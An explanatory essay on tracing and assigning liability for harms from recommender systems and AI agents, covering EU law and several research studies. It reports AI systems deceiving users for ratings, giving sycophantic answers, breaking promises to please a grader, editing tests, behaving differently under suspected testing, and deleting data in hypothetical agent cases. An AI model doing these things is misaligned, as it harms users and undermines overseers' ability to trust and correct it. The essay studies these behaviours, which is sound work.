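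This approach is reasonable for a court, which does not need definitive proof and cannot wait for it. But several weak kinds of evidence can share the same flaw. Surveys and doctors' impressions can both mistake a sign of distress for its cause. The judge also pointed out that none of the three experts regularly treats patients. This matters less than he implied, because seeing patients is a poor way to find out how they would have fared without Instagram. The psychologist Jean Twenge gave more relevant evidence for the state, testifying that people who cut down on social media in experiments became less lonely and depressed. Those experiments tested using the apps less, so they support a case against the apps more strongly than a case against how they rank content.

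### Europe's duty to reduce risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires companies to act even if no one has established who caused a harm. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess whether their services create serious risks, such as risks to children's rights, elections, public health and users' well-being. They must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing their recommender systems. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine violators up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

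The assessment has to cover risks from a service's design, how its algorithms function and how people use it. The platform must reduce those risks where it reasonably can, even if its users wanted the harmful videos or its engineers never intended to promote them. Large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user, similar to the choice that Meta's settlement will give American teenagers.

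The Commission is using these powers against addictive design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks from infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It suggested that TikTok might have to phase out infinite scrolling, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. The New Mexico judge considered changes of this kind beyond his power. The Commission's preliminary finding about rabbit holes followed in November. TikTok can contest such findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

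This approach avoids some difficult questions about the past, but causation still matters. Unless someone checks whether safety measures work, a company could meet a duty to reduce risk largely by reporting measures that make no difference. Randomized experiments are well suited to testing such measures, and the Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms.

Enforcement can also be slow, as the Commission's investigation of X since December 2023 shows. Fines go to the public budget, not to the people who were harmed, so anyone in Europe who wants compensation must still bring a claim under the Act, national law or EU product liability rules and show that the platform caused their loss.

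## Tracing an AI agent's harmful act to its cause

Someone harmed by an AI agent also has to work out what caused the loss. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending emails or making purchases. Investigators can put an agent back in the same situation, change one thing and see whether it acts the same way again, which they can't do with a social media user.

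The three sources of harm in recommender systems have counterparts in agents. Designers choose the training rewards, the written instructions and the tools, including what the agent may delete or spend. Often one company, the developer, trains the model, and another, the operator, writes instructions for it and connects it to the operator's own systems. Training produces learned behaviour. Users make the requests that start each task, and they rate answers, producing ratings that developers may use in later training. An agent also reads text while it works, such as web pages, files, error messages and notes about the user, and this text can change what it does next. Some of the text comes from outsiders, who can hide an instruction in an email that the agent will open.

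### Three cases that companies investigated

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please or agree with users when it isn't warranted. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update that made the model more sycophantic added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings had probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. If so,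 the users' ratings and the designers' decision to reward them were both causes, just as a post can rank first both because users replied to it and because designers made replies count towards its ranking.

OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it, although a few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It described its explanation as an early assessment. The explanation is plausible and comes from people who could inspect the system, but OpenAI did not report training a version without the ratings reward, so the explanation doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

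OpenAI had better evidence in a less serious case, its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. When staff compared answers to the same problems, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Goblin mentions increased at nearly the same rate in training samples with and without the Nerdy instructions. The designers had chosen the reward but had not foreseen that it would encourage these mentions or affect other personalities.

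Instructions are easier to test than rewards because testing them doesn't require retraining the model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted offensive replies on X. xAI removed parts of Grok's instructions to find which ones had caused the replies. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company blamed three passages, one of which told Grok to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a code change had accidentally restored these old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. The code change was therefore also a but-for cause. Grok's training probably was too, since another model might have produced polite replies under the same instructions.

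### Training a chatbot on users' ratings

Earlier simulations had shown that a recommender system could learn to change its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to manipulate people for good ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, and other language models rated the conversations. The researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process.

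The experiment had four settings. In one, users asked for help with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The other two involved advice about risky actions and questions about politics. Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some conversations about risky actions. After training, it encouraged users to take drugs, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views.

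In the first setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, meaning they would give good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between it and the original model. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling instead.

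The comparison before and after training is good evidence that the ratings caused the change in these simulations. But the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice. The number of real users who would do so is unknown, although the 2% result suggests a small minority could be enough.

Later work has examined real ratings. *CharacterFlywheel*, a 2026 paper on improving chat models in commercial use, reports that engineers found predictions of users' thumbs-ups unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often pressed the button at the end of a conversation, when chatbots tend to say flattering goodbyes, so a model could earn the reward through flattery. The engineers used the predictions only as one of several scores for selecting training examples.

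Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three possible sources of sycophancy, counting only unwarranted agreement as sycophantic. They first examined three sets of human choices between pairs of answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the user was often right in those cases. This weakens the idea that human feedback generally trains models to flatter, though the researchers did not train a model on these choices.

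The second source was the instructions given to an AI judge that scores answers during training. An instruction to reward supportiveness, for example, favoured answers that "validate their views". The researchers trained a small model with 20 such instructions and with 20 that favoured the opposite qualities. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the first group and 36.9% with the second. The researchers picked the 20 qualities because these seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly picked qualities increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

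The third source was the text that the model reads. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The results don't show which of the three sources matters most, because the first came from people's choices, the second from training one small model and the third from adding text to models that were already trained. The profile result does show that a company could increase unwarranted agreement by adding a memory feature, without retraining the model.

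### Which stage of training is responsible

Developers usually build a language model by first training a base model to predict text, then adjusting it in post-training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of models from before, during and after post-training.

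They avoided simply counting how often a model changed its answer, because a confident model can be influenced and still not change it. They measured the model's lead for its own answer $a$ over a suggested wrong answer $x$, and how much of that lead a suggestion removed:

$$\text{lead} = \log p(a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead}_{\text{before}} - \text{lead}_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose one model gives its own answer a 70% probability and the suggested answer 20%, so the natural log of their ratio is about 1.3. Another model gives them 95% and 2%, so the log ratio is about 3.9. If the suggestion lowers both log ratios by 2, it changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although it influenced both equally.

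Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Every base model shifted towards a claim in the question, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason, while every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base. Whether "training on human feedback" causes sycophancy therefore depends on the kind of sycophancy. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of users' ratings.

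Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a single training run of o3, an OpenAI model. Reinforcement learning uses a grader, an automated process that scores the model's actions. A model may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, or to do what its developers want. Both kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

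The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the copies had no example of an AI's behaviour to imitate. The conflict between the two parties mattered because, in earlier trials, models that learned one party's preference often assumed the others shared it.

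In the main test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran each version about 300 times.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
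| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty almost entirely stopped it from breaking them. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also compared the model's choices on harmless questions of coding style at four stages of the run. The model increasingly sided with the grader over other parties, while its choices between those other parties changed comparatively little.

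Within each version, this is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced behaviour. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the increase is weaker, because there was only one run and much else about the model changed during it. The researchers concluded that the increase was not explained by later versions absorbing the documents better. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. In one, the grader's influence on a style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In another, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe the product that OpenAI sold.

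### An agent that deletes the backups

A hypothetical case shows how investigators might combine such comparisons. A company asks an agent to cut its computing costs, and the agent deletes the only backups of its customer records. Investigators restore a copy of the company's systems and run the agent 100 times with nothing changed. They then repeat the 100 runs with one change at a time.

| What the investigators change | Deletions in 100 reruns | Difference | Plausible range of the difference |
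|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | | |
| Remove one line of the operator's instructions | 12 | −18 | −29 to −7 |
| Use the model as it was before reinforcement learning | 5 | −25 | −35 to −15 |
| Reword the user's request | 25 | −5 | −17 to +7 |

The line and the reinforcement learning both made deletion more likely. Rewording the request also made a difference, but chance could easily explain it. The investigators would need about 1,250 reruns of each version to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

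If the true rates are 30% with the line and 12% without it, at least 18 of every 30 deletions would not have happened without the line. The line was therefore a but-for cause of the original deletion with a probability of at least 60%, assuming that the reruns match the conditions on the day. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding figure is 25 out of 30, or 83%. The two add up to more than 100% because some deletions needed both. Dividing responsibility with a Shapley value would require another set of reruns, using the earlier model without the line. If that combination led to deletions in 4 of 100 runs, the line would add 1 deletion per 100 runs with the earlier model and 18 with the later one. Training would then have caused harm largely by changing how the model responded to the line.

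The earlier model may delete less because it is less capable. If it also fails to cut any costs, its 5 deletions don't show that reinforcement learning made the later model reckless. Identifying which reward was responsible would require training again without that reward. The small effect of rewording doesn't rule out the user's request as a cause. An agent that nobody had asked to save money might never have touched the backups, so the request can be a but-for cause even if its wording isn't.

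The table also leaves out the permission to delete backups. Without that permission, the count would have been zero with any model and any instructions. Reruns, like audits of feeds, can't show whether the person who wrote the line foresaw the danger.

### Returning to the moment before the act

Investigators can also rerun an agent from the middle of a task to find when things went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that keeps the earlier steps fixed and has the agent redo one step and everything after it many times.

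| Step from which the agent starts again | Deletions in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Reading the request | 30 |
| Listing what storage costs | 34 |
| Writing a plan | 41 |
| Issuing the delete command | 99 |

Redoing any of the first three steps often saves the backups, partly because the agent also gets a new chance at every later step. Shah therefore picks the latest step where a new attempt still clearly changes the outcome, which here is writing the plan. The delete command only carried out a decision the agent had already made. Shah tested the method on artificial examples with known answers and excluded real tools whose actions have lasting effects. The method identifies when the agent committed to the deletion, but not whether its instructions, its training or something it had read caused it to.

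An agent may act differently when rerun from the same point. Shah notes that models running on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a different problem in the software around the model. They saved 24 moments from a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued from each using a fixed rule instead of a model. The restored copies were identical to the saved ones, yet they diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 at a 20% failure rate. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. When the researchers restored that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

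The copies had always agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the fault. The final scores were the same in every case, so such an error may not matter when investigators only want to know how often something happens, but it matters much more if they claim to have reproduced a particular run.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

Reruns are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to read the log of a failed task and identify the cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

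The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On a more carefully built system with long logs, the best method found the right step less than 9% of the time. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because an agent may act many times and a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

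Some later methods use a model's internal states as it reads the log. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that these states only weakly separated the step that started a failure from other steps, and trained another model to make the difference clearer. Better labels would also help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, whose creators made 12,326 labels by replaying a run up to a certain step and inserting an error. The cause is then known, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own.

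Other methods test whether a suspected step caused the harm. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces the step, reruns what follows and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement leads to success. This rule can mislead when an agent's behaviour varies between runs. If 70 of 100 unchanged reruns leave the backups intact, three replacements that make no difference still have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Investigators need to compare the replacements with unchanged reruns from the same step.

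### What investigators need to keep

Investigators can't do any of this without records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) proposed that investigators should have logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. They distinguished between what a company should include in an incident report and what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. The retained records matter most for reruns, which require the exact model version, the full instructions and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the company kept only the agent's final message, investigators could not determine the cause in the backups case.

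Logs should begin well before the harm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that an agent can fail without an error message because of an early decision whose effects appear many steps later. Logs should also record where each piece of text came from. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers moved a false claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or its memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

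The agent's own explanation is less reliable. When Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It is unclear whether this reasoning led to the advice or was only an excuse for it, so investigators should treat it as a hypothesis to test.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes between analysing a single incident and looking for patterns across many, and describes both as at an early stage. Finding a pattern requires a baseline, as measuring amplification does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of simulated attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones reached the agent through responses from online services. But 84.6% of all the tasks they could classify used that route, so the figure isn't evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to it.

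### Easier and harder than with a feed

A developer that saves its AI agent's models can run an old version at any time, whereas nobody can now rebuild YouTube's recommender from before 2019. Rerunning an incident on a copy of the agent also doesn't change what other people see or what the model later learns. The rerun repeats the incident itself, while an experiment on a feed compares groups of different people.

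Rare acts are a serious difficulty. A platform records millions of clicks a day, but an agent might delete backups only once in 10,000 tasks. A hundred reruns would almost certainly show no deletions, and investigators would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They could start the reruns from a later step, where deletion is more likely, but would learn nothing about what brought the agent to that point.

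The agent's surroundings change as well. Websites are updated, and a person who has already answered the agent's questions can't answer them afresh. The agent also alters the systems it works on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents worked through a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers gave them a correct version of the code before each one, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. If investigators correct an early mistake in the log but leave the damaged files in place, they measure only the effect of what the agent read in the log.

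Finally, a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognized a choice between the grader and users as a test and sided with the users. One did so because it expected graders to reward that answer. The researchers had changed the models' beliefs through training partly to avoid this problem. In the backups case, an agent that noticed it was working on a copy might delete less often than the 30% that investigators would have found on the real system. Removing the operator's line could also distort the comparisons if it made the situation look more like a test.

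## Who should answer for harm done by an AI agent

Knowing exactly why an agent deleted a company's backups would not settle who should pay for the loss or whether anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is to blame for harm done by a machine that learns for itself.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. In another example, a robot pet learns to gallop to save battery power and runs into a child. Matthias builds a four-step argument on these examples.

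1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the particular facts and being able to choose differently.
2. The maker of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation, because its rules change while it operates.
3. The machine's users can't do so either, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or operates where no expert is available.
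4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the things the machine does.

Ordinary products don't create this gap. Someone who burns down their own house with a normal candle is responsible, because they know how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thought learning machines fit neither case. Errors are unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error, and most people would not give up what such machines can do.

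### What makers can foresee

The requirement to know the particular facts is too demanding. In 2019 Meta could not have named the next teenager whose account Instagram would recommend to a groomer, but it knew from its own test that such recommendations were common. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school can't know which child will step into the road, but is still responsible for hitting one. Matthias rejected this kind of answer in a footnote, because even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, a particular lift may not. That is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without being certain of the result.

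Makers can also control how often something happens, even when they can't predict each case, so it is wrong to say that they lack control. Meta can't predict exactly who will see an advert, but its correction for housing adverts greatly reduced their racial skew. The maker of the lift could likewise add a rule that nobody waits more than five minutes, whatever the machine has learned. Companies can also compare designs in experiments before choosing one, as researchers did when they tested less hostile feeds.

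This evidence has limits. Some effects, such as that of the celebrity bedtime campaign, are very hard to foresee, and an agent's rarest mistakes may not appear even in thousands of tests. Makers can control the rate of a harm they know about or could reasonably have discovered, but not the rate of one nobody could have expected.

Matthias was more convincing about users, because someone who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up can't know what the model will learn from millions of ratings. But users' behaviour is less of an excuse for a company that can predict it.

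The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that harmful misuse of Meta's chatbots was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". An expert on child exploitation testified that adults and teenagers could misuse the chatbots for sexualized conversations. Meta had presented evidence that teenagers often get around its safety tools, yet, according to the judge, it expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as instructed.

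The judge ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. This is one trial judge's finding about one kind of misuse, and it doesn't establish that every strange use of a chatbot is foreseeable. The order is demanding because no developer can guarantee that a learned model will never break a rule.

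### Why some people think a gap remains

Defenders of the gap can accept all this and still object. Suppose a developer tests an agent thoroughly, knows that perhaps one task in a million will go badly wrong, and reasonably concludes that the benefits outweigh that risk. The agent then invents a story about a stranger, who loses a job because of it. If an employee had made up the story, the stranger could blame that person and demand an explanation. But the developer acted reasonably, so compensation would help the stranger without identifying a wrongdoer.

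This reply is convincing about blame but much less so as an argument that nobody should pay, because a society can make a company pay without deciding that it did wrong. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which hides this difference. The reply also applies only if the developer was careful. Matthias conceded in another footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly warning about its dangers.

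In practice, agents also sometimes act with no identifiable human in a position of responsibility, as Shruti Rajagopalan points out in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Some people propose making agents legal persons, as corporations are, but this would not supply a responsible human. Rajagopalan replies that corporations, and even rivers with legal personality, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question and replace.

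### Three rules applied to one case

An invented case shows how different rules would deal with a harm that many people helped to cause. A developer sells an agent that does household tasks and retrains it every month on users' ratings. Users give higher ratings when the agent finishes without asking questions, so it learns to ask fewer. One user asks it to free up space in a shared online folder, and it deletes the only copies of family photos belonging to a neighbour who has never used the agent.

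Suppose the agent does 5 million such clean-ups a year. Before the developer trained it on ratings, it deleted someone else's files in 2 of every 100,000 clean-ups. The rate is now 10 in 100,000, or 500 deletions a year, and each costs the owner €2,000 on average. If the agent had to ask before deleting other people's files, deletions would fall to 100 a year, saving owners €800,000 a year.

Under a **fault rule**, the developer pays only if it was careless. If the extra question would cost €300,000 a year in lost convenience, leaving it out was careless, because the question would prevent much more harm than that. If it would cost €1.2 million, leaving it out may have been reasonable, in which case the neighbour gets nothing. The 100 people a year who lose files despite the question also get nothing.

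Under **strict liability**, the developer pays for every deletion, however careful it was. If adding the question cost €300,000, the developer would still add it, because its total costs would fall from €1 million to €500,000. If adding it cost €1.2 million, the developer would leave it out and pay the €1 million. In this example, both rules encourage the same precaution if courts know the true costs, but only strict liability compensates all the owners. However, it may discourage companies from offering a useful product whose benefits go mostly to other people.

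Under a rule that ties duties to control, each party is responsible for what it could have changed. The developer is responsible for choosing to train on ratings, whose effect it could have measured, and the user for giving the agent access to a shared folder. The people who rated the agent had almost no control, so they owe nothing. This rule best matches Matthias's idea that responsibility requires control, but the harmed neighbour has to find out who controlled what.

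| | Fault | Strict liability | Duties tied to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the neighbour must show | The developer was careless, and care would have saved the photos | The agent deleted the photos | A particular party could have prevented the loss and failed in its duty |
| Who bears the loss if everyone was careful | The neighbour | The developer | The neighbour |
| Why users' ratings matter | The developer may have had reason to foresee what they would teach | They don't affect the claim | The developer decided to train on them |

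Strict liability seems fairest when the person harmed, like the neighbour, neither chose the agent nor benefited from it. The companies could then divide the compensation among themselves according to how much control each had. Fault is still useful for deciding who deserves punishment.

### Judging agents without intentions

Some legal claims depend on what a person knew or intended. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warned that companies might escape such claims because AI systems do not have intentions the way humans do.

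Ayres and Balkin proposed two ways to assign responsibility for harm done by an AI system. Courts could presume that the system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Alternatively, they could apply an objective standard, asking whether the people who designed, maintained and used the system took reasonable care. In both cases people or companies are responsible, not the software. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a list of crimes, Ayres and Balkin would compare it to a badly designed product, not a careless journalist, and say the developer should have tested it, filtered its output and warned users. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

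Ayres and Balkin argued that the law considers a speaker's state of mind mainly to protect human freedom, since people might otherwise stay silent for fear of being sued. Software has no such freedom to protect. One objection is that developers who fear lawsuits might make their models refuse to discuss politicians at all, and users would lose useful answers. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a malicious human speaker just because listeners want to hear the speech. But this reply is weaker when the error is careless, because the law often protects careless human criticism of politicians.

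Gervais and Nay (2026) offer a rival approach in *The Phantom Agent*. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional, citing experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. They do not think this requires making the agent a legal person. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives their view some support, since o3 broke its promise far more often when it believed that its grader rewarded finishing the task, which looks like acting for a purpose, whatever was happening inside the model.

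The disagreement matters most for wrongs such as fraud. If a carefully trained sales agent lies to a customer, a test of reasonable care might clear the company that trained it. But careful training might be no defence if a court treats the lie as intentional and attributes it to the company. Ayres and Balkin's presumption about foreseeable consequences would narrow this difference.

Both approaches deal with harm after it happens. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. That could prevent some harm, but courts would still need a rule for cases where the design failed.

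### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), comes close to strict liability. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public has a right to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

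Courts judging a product's safety must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. According to the Directive's introduction, manufacturers whose products can start to behave in unexpected ways by design should still have to answer for any harm that results. This is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion.

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software or updates still within their control. If continued learning substantially changes an AI system, the law treats it as a new product from the date of the change. An agent first sold in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules after retraining, although courts have yet to settle this.

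A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that, while the product was under its control, even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This leaves a small responsibility gap, though member states may close it in some circumstances. The developer in the photo case could not use this defence if an ordinary test would have shown that deletions had risen fivefold.

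The Directive also makes such cases easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

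The developer also can't subtract a share for the users whose ratings trained the agent to delete files, because third parties' actions don't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The neighbour's own carelessness could reduce it. Courts therefore don't need a Shapley value to decide what the neighbour receives.

Even so, the Directive would not help in the earlier case of the deleted backups. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The neighbour's photos qualify, but compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law.

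### What companies need to keep

A court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has. The court will presume a defect if a product lacks record-keeping that other laws require, but this rule does not require every developer to keep everything an investigation might need. Which records a developer should keep depends on the comparisons that investigators would have to make.

| Question about the deleted photos | What investigators would need |
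|---|---|
| What did the agent do, and why at that moment? | Logs of its actions, instructions, permissions and everything it read |
| Would an earlier version have done the same? | Every released model, and copies saved before and after each change in training |
| Did users' ratings teach it to stop asking? | A version trained without the ratings, used by a randomly chosen group |
| Did anyone know about the risk? | Dated records of each reward change, its purpose, the test results and the rejected alternatives |
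| Is the company's explanation true? | Access for outsiders to rerun the models and question staff |

The group without the ratings is called a held-out group, and it has to be large enough to reveal rare harms. If it accounts for 1% of the 5 million clean-ups, the developer should expect about 1 deletion a year instead of 5. Chance could easily hide a difference between such small numbers. With 10%, the developer should expect about 10 deletions instead of 50, a much clearer difference. The developer must also stop the held-out group's model from learning from everyone else's ratings. Otherwise the comparison would have the same fault as a feed experiment in which both groups share one model.

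Records of reward changes can show what managers knew, which a rerun cannot. OpenAI could say that it had added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training, but an outsider would also want to know what its staff expected the ratings to do. A record made before the release is better evidence of those expectations than an explanation written after a scandal.

Under the Directive, people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, up to a limit of ten years after the product went on the market. A developer that deletes its logs after 90 days could leave both sides without evidence. But a household agent's logs contain private messages, so keeping all of them for ten years would put privacy at risk. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the models and reward records for ten years and delete most logs sooner unless someone reports a harm.

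The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called for independent investigations after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

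### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether training encourages models to undermine human control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,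 had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the project but judged that it fell short of the promise.

These assessors can see things that academics working with social media companies usually could not. For example, the 2020 collaboration's paper on chronological feeds did not mention Meta's emergency changes to the ranking. An assessor who follows a model through training is more likely to notice such a change. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss problems from earlier in development. Assessors can also report sooner. METR published an assessment three weeks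 after Anthropic announced its access, whereas the first papers from the Meta collaboration appeared almost three years after the election they studied.

The academics had more freedom to publish, however, because Meta could not veto their findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning in full. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

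Before the access began, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. More staff and stricter rules on conflicts of interest could address the first two problems. Fixing the third would require a law or a contract that the company could not end at will. Academic partnerships have the same problem, since a platform can decline to start another one.

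Neither arrangement was designed to help an injured person prove a claim. A court can compel a company to hand over documents and can examine trade secrets without publishing them. Meta's internal test about teenagers and groomers appears in the New Mexico judgment because the state put it in evidence at trial.
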